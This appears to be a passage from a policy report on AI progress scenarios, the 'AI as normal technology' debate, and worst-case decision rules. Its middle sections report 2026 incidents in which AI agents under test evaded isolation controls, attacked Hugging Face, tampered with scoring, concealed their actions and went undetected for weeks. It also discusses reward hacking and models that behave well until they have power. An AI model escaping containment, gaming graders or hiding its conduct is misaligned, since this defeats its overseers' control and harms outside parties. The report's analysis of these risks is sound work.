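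|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 horizon | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 4 | 3 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | 5 | 4 |

The days in this table appear to be 24-hour days, since the paper's "month" is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. Twenty-four such days are 576 hours of work, more than three months of full-time employment. Assuming eight-hour working days would underestimate the horizon by a factor of three.

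If progress stalls, the best AI of 2030 resembles that of 2025. It quickly does tasks that take people hours, but it needs detailed instructions and checking, and it loses track of what it is doing on longer tasks. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for tasks of hours or days, while people define the task and review important decisions. If progress continues, AI completes month-long professional projects under high-level direction, as long as the work is entirely digital. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive tasks and needs little direction, though robots still mostly lag behind human workers. The paper treats superintelligence as a speculative variant of this last scenario.

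Each class has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft got much faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Researchers discovered many antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s, then found fewer as the easy discoveries ran out. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially as new methods replaced old ones. These cases give little help in predicting which of the four paths AI will follow.

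The accelerating class depends heavily on its 10 percent figure, which the authors call "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30 percent less time than the one before, AI would reach that class in 2027. With 3 percent it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. The rule also cannot describe progress literally for long. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes only 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the formula would give an infinite horizon in 2031.

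The paper uses these extrapolations to supplement published research and interviews with nine experts. When asked what they expected in 2030, the experts described something between slowing and continued progress. Some also found a plateau plausible, and some found human-level AI or superintelligence plausible. The paper keeps all four classes because the evidence could not rule any of them out, and it assigns no probabilities. Keeping every class that can't be ruled out is sensible for a planning range, but that test is easy to pass. Even the case against a plateau is only that some new ideas are likely and that bigger models should still bring at least small improvements.

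### The lower bounds meet 2026

On software tasks, AI has already gone beyond the level that the OECD's stall allowed for 2030. The OECD published its four classes in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Doubling 137 minutes puts the stall's plateau at about 4.6 hours, and Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours. Part of the gap comes from METR's new tasks, on which GPT-5, the model behind the 137 minutes, scored 214 minutes. Doubling that raises the plateau to about 7 hours, which is still well below 12 but inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's reading of at least 16 hours makes the case much stronger.

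Progress could still stall. Hobbs and colleagues say that rapid progress might last until 2027 and then plateau. Planners therefore have good reason to keep a stall in their range of scenarios, but they should assume that it would leave AI at its late 2026 capabilities, which were already well beyond those of 2025.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios the Centre for Future Generations finished in 2025, includes a more detailed version of this lower bound. In its Plateau scenario, developers run short of high-quality data, and general-purpose agents remain weak. Investors lose interest in giant data centres, and progress has levelled off by late 2026. Major cyber incidents remain rare in the opening months.

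CFG got some things right. It predicted that coding agents would become routine by mid-2026 and that reward hacking would cause trouble. In reward hacking, a model satisfies an automatic grader without doing the task properly.

Investment kept growing, however. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 percent more than in 2025. Capabilities also kept improving. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which humans can solve every environment, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent at launch in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent in September with its standard setup. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, although Epoch corrected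 the problems between those dates.

Reward hacking also turned out differently than in Plateau, where gaming the grader is one of the weaknesses that hold AI back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack took considerable skill, and METR's investigation in August found that it seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring software worked.

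High test scores can mislead because test questions leak into training data and developers tune models to popular benchmarks, as the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). These problems would be a serious objection to any precise estimate of how much AI improved in 2026, but they are a much weaker defense of Plateau, whose funding forecast was also wrong.

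### AI that does AI research

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, better systems could speed up the research that produces their successors. The capability trend would then steepen. Sarma and colleagues describe three views of what would follow. Some researchers expect improvement to stay gradual enough for outsiders to watch and respond. Others expect a feedback loop inside a company to compress years of progress into months or weeks. A third group thinks shortages of computing power, data or new ideas could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI research is fully automated.

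The strongest evidence for a loop comes from the companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days.

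Tests outside the companies have had more mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Help Net Security reported in September that, in OpenAI's own data, more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

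People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now old, and another trial, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, found that programmers completed tasks 26 percent faster with AI. The METR trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work, including those of researchers at AI companies.

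Automation could grow quickly without speeding up progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more of it just to keep up their present pace as discoveries get harder. The Epoch index fits this explanation so far, as it was still rising at about its usual rate in September, after months of fast-growing automation at Anthropic. But models take time to train and release, so any gains from the summer's automated research may not have appeared yet. The evidence doesn't show that acceleration has begun, but it is enough to keep acceleration in the range.

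### Compute, power, data and money

Physical limits look more likely to slow progress around 2030 than by the end of 2027. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Training it might take about 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with about 20 for all data centres in the United States. Power would probably be the first serious constraint, with chip production and data becoming constraints at about the same time or slightly later.

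Money could run short sooner. The computing cost of a frontier training run rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $86 billion in five years. Investors would pay this only if they expected very large returns. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave them some reason to doubt such returns. It was the company's largest model and cost 15 times as much per word of output as the older GPT-4o, yet users in blind comparisons did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 did score higher on a range of benchmarks, so this case is disputed.

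The effect of a data shortage is harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2026 and 2032 developers will use up the high-quality public text written by people. Developers can turn to video, audio and synthetic data, which AI generates. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so a shortage could slow progress in law or management while progress in coding continues. The 2026 results in mathematics are therefore weaker evidence against a data shortage than they appear.

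Developers can also decide to stop. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The extrapolation formula has no term for such a decision or for a law that forces one. It is also fitted to years in which companies almost always kept going, so it will not predict a slowdown that companies or governments choose.

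### Which signals deserve weight?

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals that people use to judge how AI will develop. They give a high rating to growth in computing power, capital investment, and the general shift of expert forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, get a medium rating. Predictions of particular years and forecasts of economic effects get a low rating.

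The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, and the report states that they don't measure how accurately it predicts dates. Two of the three high ratings also look generous. The companies that invest the most are often those with the boldest predictions, and they may spend heavily just because they fear falling behind. Forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they can easily make the same mistakes. The report acknowledges both problems. It also discloses that language models wrote most of the first draft, under human direction and review, which is awkward for a document that rates evidence about AI.

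Growth in computing power is the most solid of the six signals, but it is an input. It can show that developers have the means to continue, but not what the resulting systems will be able to do. Time horizons come closer to showing that, but they are not among the six. The paper discusses measures of capability separately because of the problems with benchmarks.

They recommend that governments agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their assumptions, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. An official who adopted these triggers today would have trouble telling whether either event had happened. A two-week project takes a person about 80 hours, five times the length at which METR's measurements become unreliable, and the companies automating AI research have the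 best data on it.

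## Do slow adoption and existing institutions limit how bad things can get?

A capable AI model changes very little until somebody uses it, and Narayanan and Kapoor base most of their case on this. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think their argument holds even if AI research speeds up enormously, because they expect benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. If they are right, the steep projections from METR's data matter less than they seem, since firms and governments could adopt a model with a 2,200-hour time horizon only as fast as they reorganise around it.

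### From invention to everyday use

Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the route from research to social change into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as an AI code editor, an example from Narayanan's slides. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, often after firms have reorganised and laws have changed.

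Innovation is quick where mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That loop took over two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road in each round. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even in each firm.

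Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are the treatment for sepsis.

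They use electricity as their example of diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors barely affected measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

### Access in exchange for reliability

Slow adoption alone would only postpone a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions would prevent one because organisations give a system important responsibilities only after it has performed reliably in lesser ones. Suppose somebody tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. However, a system might behave well only until it had enough power to misbehave.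 Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, but they say developers already test for it and better AI will help detect it.

They then add safeguards from ordinary engineering. Auditors can check a system before its release and periodically afterwards, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Outside the firm, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards.

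The value of these layers depends on whether they fail independently. Three independent checks that each miss one dangerous action in ten would together miss one in a thousand. But if a single mistake can disable all three, the combined miss rate may be no better than one in ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the market worked this way partly because it is easy to see who caused a car crash. The harms of social media are much harder to trace to a company, and neither markets nor regulators have handled them well. The essay also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission when the question is how bad things can get.

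### Adoption in 2026

A well-known figure is that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours implies that people were about a quarter more productive while using it.

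The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI nearly five years later. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI to draft one letter the same as one that has handed over its customer service to AI.

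Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were "scaling" AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Programmers, who adopted AI early, show a similar gap between use and results. MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180 percent in coding activity but only 30 percent in software releases, with no matching rise in downloads.

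These numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. Capability rose very quickly during the same period, but businesses gained much less from it than the benchmarks would suggest. An official planning for unemployment in 2027 should give this evidence considerable weight.

Slow adoption is weak evidence against catastrophe, because harm need not grow in proportion to use. Nageswaran, in *Do humans know when to stop?*, relays an argument by the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch that AI becomes dangerous long before it becomes reliable enough to replace workers. A system that replaces a worker must succeed almost every time on varied and messy tasks, while an attacker can often try again after failing. Suppose the outcome of each attempt or task is independent of the others. An attacker with an even chance of breaking in on each attempt would succeed at least once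 in five attempts 97 percent of the time. An office system that completes each task correctly 95 percent of the time would get through a day of 20 tasks without an error only 36 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success but only about 70 minutes at 80 percent. The gap suggests that AI may be useful to attackers much sooner than to employers, because attackers can tolerate more failures. Low adoption can therefore reflect unreliability even when AI is already capable enough to do harm.

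### Who sets the pace?

In its 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, although the boldest ones determine the pace. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which required no purchasing committee or training course. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and in a survey of government employees 51 percent used it daily or several times a week.

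This is a good answer to the claim that institutions must approve a technology before it matters, but a weaker one on access. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe, even though nobody at the hospital has audited the tool. That protection weakens as doctors become busier or more trusting, which adoption surveys don't measure.

The project's counterexample on access is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025, after an untested update went live, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect embarrassing failures in minor roles to keep a system out of major ones. The Grok case suggests that a company in a hurry may treat such a failure as a minor, temporary problem.

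The project also disputes that the feedback loop behind self-driving cars had to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the cars may have taken two decades because present AI learns inefficiently from data, which could improve. The project accepts that factories and robots will take longer.

It agrees that the layers of control are valuable while AI is near human level, mainly because they provide more time, but doubts that they would work against something much more capable. It compares this to espionage, where an agency may have excellent computer security and still have to worry that some of its own staff work for the enemy. Adding more AI systems to guard a network would not help if those systems are misaligned too.

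### Danger before deployment

The project's most important objection concerns AI companies, which it expects to be among the three early adopters that matter most, along with the government and the armed forces. The companies are lightly regulated, unusually skilled with AI, and free to use a new model before releasing it. If AI can improve AI research, a company might go from useful assistants to extremely capable systems while hospitals and banks are still running pilot schemes. Such a system could then help its owners get past the institutions meant to restrain it, or get past them itself.

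AI companies have adopted AI far more heavily than other businesses. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code, while only about a fifth of American businesses were using AI at all. Slow adoption may limit the danger elsewhere, but it hardly does so at the companies that adopt first.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they expect the automation of AI research to keep increasing gradually, as it has for years, while other bottlenecks limit overall progress. They also argue that building a system that can do everything people do requires long experience of the real world, because much of the necessary knowledge isn't available in a laboratory. The AI Futures Project answers that gradual growth can still be very fast. The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't settle the disagreement, since companies have automated much of their work without a clear acceleration in capability.

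The objection holds even without superintelligence or faster research, as long as a model is good at one dangerous activity, such as breaking into computers, while a company is still training or testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about earned access assumes that the early trials are harmless, like the robot's trip for paperclips. But to find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, often with its usual restrictions removed.

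### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face began in such a trial. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company had never released and was running with reduced safeguards. The agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

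The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that some of the assigned tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. Agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test, and some tried to interfere with the scoring or conceal what they had done. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that advocates a moratorium on AI development, compares the test to taking the handcuffs off a group of prisoners. Because restrictions were missing, the incident is a poor guide to how a released product behaves, and the most dangerous version of a model may be the one inside the laboratory.

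Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pause, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's pause, and Press Trust of India reported the September pause.

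| Developer | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

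Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By then, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and a Senate inquiry into the breach had begun. The White House obtained a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

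Existing institutions had some effect. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack and made it public, and the developers gave up weeks of work in a very competitive market. A rule that applies only when a firm sells or uses an AI system would have done little, because OpenAI had never released the main model involved. The pauses were also voluntary, and an agent got out again about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI's newest model by December was GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September pause and the shelved release had not held the company back for long.

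The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission a month before the July attack, and that nobody took decisive action. This is some evidence against the idea that a minor failure leads to shutdown and redesign. A likely explanation comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of safety races, in which companies neglect safety when others bear the consequences. Here, Hugging Face bore much of the harm.

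### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

The two authors revised their position in a September piece, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology). They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, including hacking, while remaining poor at others.

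These are substantial concessions. The 2025 essay treated the pace of AI research as largely irrelevant because danger would come with deployment, but the 2026 incidents involved models that companies were still testing or training. Narayanan and Kapoor now want developers to be liable for what their agents do. They also want investment in controls outside the model and standards for how companies govern themselves.

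They still see the incidents mainly as security failures. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, though controls will need continual improvement as agents become more capable. They think an extra dollar would probably do more good if spent on control than on alignment. Neither control nor alignment would stop a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to attack, so they also want stronger defences against specific dangers, most urgently cyberattacks.

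They argue that events have supported their "continuity" hypothesis that bad behaviour will become visible while AI is still far from able to do serious harm. The agents left obvious traces, and the public reaction was fierce. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a related argument from the example of the Morris worm, a student's experiment that in 1988 disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Because the damage was accidental and limited, institutions could prepare for deliberate attacks.

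The continuity hypothesis has done reasonably well so far, but the evidence for it is biased because investigators can study only the incidents that somebody noticed, which will tend to involve agents that hid badly. Silicon Prairies also quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president, who was troubled that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks". A more capable model might leave fewer traces, and a first serious accident might cause irreparable damage. Narayanan and Kapoor do leave room for failure, calling it an open question whether the public reaction will change how companies behave.

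### Where the two camps agree

The joint essay in Asterisk from November 2025 shows that the two camps were closer than their slogans suggest. Both expected that as long as AI fell short of strong AGI, it would spread gradually and people would move to other tasks as it took over some of their work. None of the authors would have been very surprised if AI in 2029 still could not reliably book a flight. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be a normal technology, and their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

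Their dispute over diffusion is therefore mostly about whether strong AGI can be developed inside a laboratory. If it can't, slow adoption gives governments years to see economic disruption coming. If it can, adoption figures could stay modest until shortly before they became irrelevant. Either way, low adoption doesn't limit what an unreleased model could do to computers outside the lab.

The essay also reports agreement among its six contributors that alignment remains unsolved and that tests often fail to detect misalignment. People should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. OpenAI's July evaluation fell well short of that standard, whichever camp is right about superintelligence.

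They also agreed that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and asked that information about safety incidents quickly reach people outside the companies. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that unknown agents had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Detailed reports followed on 26 August. According to thezvi, OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. These evaluators could shorten such delays if they have the right to publish what they find.

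## When is it rational to decide by the worst case?

Faster reporting would tell officials more about past incidents, but they would still need a rule for deciding about harms that nobody has seen yet. The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's payoff by its probability and adding the results.

Two other rules work without probabilities. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951. Under this rule, people choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference in value between an option's outcome in some future and the best outcome any option would have had in that same future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's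 *Precautionary Principles* notes that maximin only requires people to rank outcomes from best to worst, while calculating regret also requires them to say how much better one outcome is than another.

### One table, three rules

The payoffs below are invented for illustration. A government can wait and pass no new rules, restrict AI by licensing the training of frontier models, or build resilience by spending on defences. "Loss of control" means AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them.

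| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 6 | −100 |
| Restrict | 4 | 2 | −20 |
| Build resilience | 8 | 7 | −60 |

An official who uses maximin looks only at the worst payoffs, −100, −20 and −60, and restricts. For minimax regret, the official subtracts each payoff from the best one in its column:

| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Loss of control | Largest regret |
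|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Restrict | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Build resilience | 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The answer is again to restrict, because restricting never leaves the government more than 6 short of the best choice, while building resilience could leave it 40 short.

Let p be the probability of loss of control, and suppose that slow and continued progress are equally likely. The expected value is then 8 − 108p for waiting, 3 − 23p for restricting and 7.5 − 67.5p for building resilience. Waiting is best if p is below about 1.2 percent, resilience is best from there to about 10 percent, and restricting is best above that. An official who puts the chance at 5 percent and maximizes expected value would build resilience. Under maximin, the same official would restrict, even if the chance were one in a billion.

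Expected-value reasoning can also lead to a preoccupation with catastrophe. The philosopher Huw Price explains in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If the three loss-of-control payoffs were a hundred times worse, restricting would be best at any probability above about 0.11 percent. Bostrom (2013) takes this much further, arguing that on many theories of value, even a small reduction in the risk of losing humanity's entire future has enormous expected value. His "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

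Maxipok and maximin have different implications for most AI safety work. Suppose better testing halves the chance of losing control of AI but would not make the loss any less bad if it happened. The tests are extremely valuable under maxipok but worthless under maximin, because the worst outcome has not changed. People who defend testing or alignment research by pointing to the worst case are therefore usually relying on a judgement about probability, even if they never state one.

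### Adding a fourth future

Now suppose an adviser warns that whoever runs the licensing system, or the few firms it favours, could use their control of AI to seize power. The adviser adds this future to the table, with payoffs of −10 for waiting, −120 for restricting and −5 for resilience.

| Option | Worst payoff, three futures | Worst payoff, four futures | Largest regret, three futures | Largest regret, four futures |
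|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | −100 | 80 | 80 |
| Restrict | −20 | −120 | 6 | 115 |
| Build resilience | −60 | −60 | 40 | 40 |

Under both worst-case rules, the official now builds resilience. The adviser only had to add a seizure of power to the table with a bad enough payoff, and did not have to show that it was likely. Any payoff below −60 for restricting in that scenario would have been enough under maximin, and any payoff below −45 under minimax regret.

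Under expected value, the effect depends on how likely the new future is. If a seizure of power has a 1 percent chance, restricting is best when the chance of losing control is above about 12.6 percent, instead of 10 percent. If it has a 5 percent chance, the threshold rises to about 22.5 percent. A one-in-a-million chance would barely change the threshold.

Officials who use maximin or minimax regret therefore still have to judge likelihood, but they do it earlier and more crudely, when they decide which futures to admit. An official persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that licensing could lead to government control of research might admit the fourth future. Another who considers that far-fetched would leave it out and choose to restrict. Both would be reasoning correctly from the worst case, so they would have to settle their dispute by arguing about what is plausible, as scenario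 writers do.

The choice under minimax regret also depends on which options are listed. Suppose we keep the original three futures and add an option to subsidise AI, which pays 10 under slow progress, 50 under continued progress and −200 if control is lost. Its largest regret is 180, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But its payoff of 50 raises the regret of every other option under continued progress. The largest regret is now 48 for restricting and 43 for resilience, so the official switches to resilience.

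Scholars disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is the cautious rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary, or fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Treating the lake could lead to both harms, for a total of −17, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so someone using maximin would leave the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 for treating it and 7 for doing nothing, so someone using minimax regret would treat it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, and he defends maximin. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up.

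### When is maximin defensible?

John Rawls, the political philosopher who made maximin famous, called it an unusual rule that suits only special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's account of those circumstances into a precautionary principle. Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, quotes the example Gardiner starts from. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, choosing the $50 option is plainly sensible. Gardiner would use maximin when four conditions hold:

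- People have no reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

AI comes close to meeting the condition about likelihoods. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer. Many economists would object that people's choices always reveal some probability. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his Labradors' choices, but the dogs still face real uncertainty.

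But Sunstein thinks that regulators rarely face pure uncertainty and can usually place the probability within some range. That may be enough to choose a policy. If analysts agreed only that the chance of losing control was between 2 and 9 percent, resilience would have the highest expected value in the three-future table anywhere in that range. An official who used maximin would ignore the range and choose restriction.

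The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Jonathan Aldred, another defender of precaution, reads the condition differently. He argues that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so a person could value new medicines very highly and still refuse to risk extinction for them. This makes the condition easier to meet, but people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits whenever they drive to a restaurant. A defender of Aldred's view has to explain why a small enough risk of extinction would be different. The most likely answer is that extinction also takes away the future, which returns to Bostrom's argument.

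Human extinction clearly satisfies the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but the option people choose must also be acceptable at its worst. With three futures, restricting guarantees at least −20, which a government might tolerate. With four futures, the best guarantee is −60, so maximin no longer secures an acceptable outcome.

Whether loss of control is realistic depends on the standard. David Resnik, who defends his own version of the precautionary principle, requires scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based on grounds such as coherence, analogy or precedent, but doesn't require even a minimal probability. The incidents of 2026 are a precedent for AI agents escaping a test and attacking outsiders, though not for AI taking power from a government. People have seized power many times, so the fourth future meets Resnik's standard at least as easily as the third.

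On this evidence, Gardiner's conditions support precautions that require little sacrifice, but not strict licensing, mainly because the gains from AI matter too much and licensing may have an unacceptable worst case of its own. For example, a developer that secures the computers on which it tests a model's hacking skills gives up almost nothing and removes a route to serious harm. It can see that this is worthwhile without estimating how likely the harm is.

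Sunstein worries that the argument becomes trivial at this point, since people should obviously pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe. In practice, organisations often fail to take such precautions, and Narayanan and Kapoor think OpenAI failed to do so before the Hugging Face attack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the older example of asbestos, whose danger authorities disregarded for lack of scientific proof until it was too late for many people.

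Maximin also works poorly for someone who faces several possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society with many hazards of unknown probability that might be catastrophic, and many others that are very bad and up to 90 percent likely. If it spends whatever is necessary on the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the likely disasters. A government has to think about pandemics, nuclear war and AI at the same time, so it cannot treat each as the only worst case.

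A compromise is to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, while still considering other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution on the ground that people may reasonably be averse to risk, rather than because they dislike unknown probabilities. In a law review article, Kolt similarly recommends that cost-benefit analysis of new AI rules give greater weight to worst-case outcomes. In the three-future table, an official who thinks loss of control has a 5 percent chance would restrict if they weighed it as if it had 11 percent, but not 8 percent, so the choice of weight effectively decides the policy. How much extra weight is reasonable remains an open question.

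### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that remote disasters can dominate an expected-value calculation, even though their huge losses are multiplied by tiny probabilities. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he describes a race between how fast probabilities fall and how fast damages rise as outcomes become more extreme. A distribution has a thin tail if probabilities fall exponentially or faster, and a fat tail if they fall more slowly, for example as an inverse power of the outcome's size.

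His example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if greenhouse gases double. He fitted two curves to agree on the more ordinary outcomes.

| Warming of at least | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |

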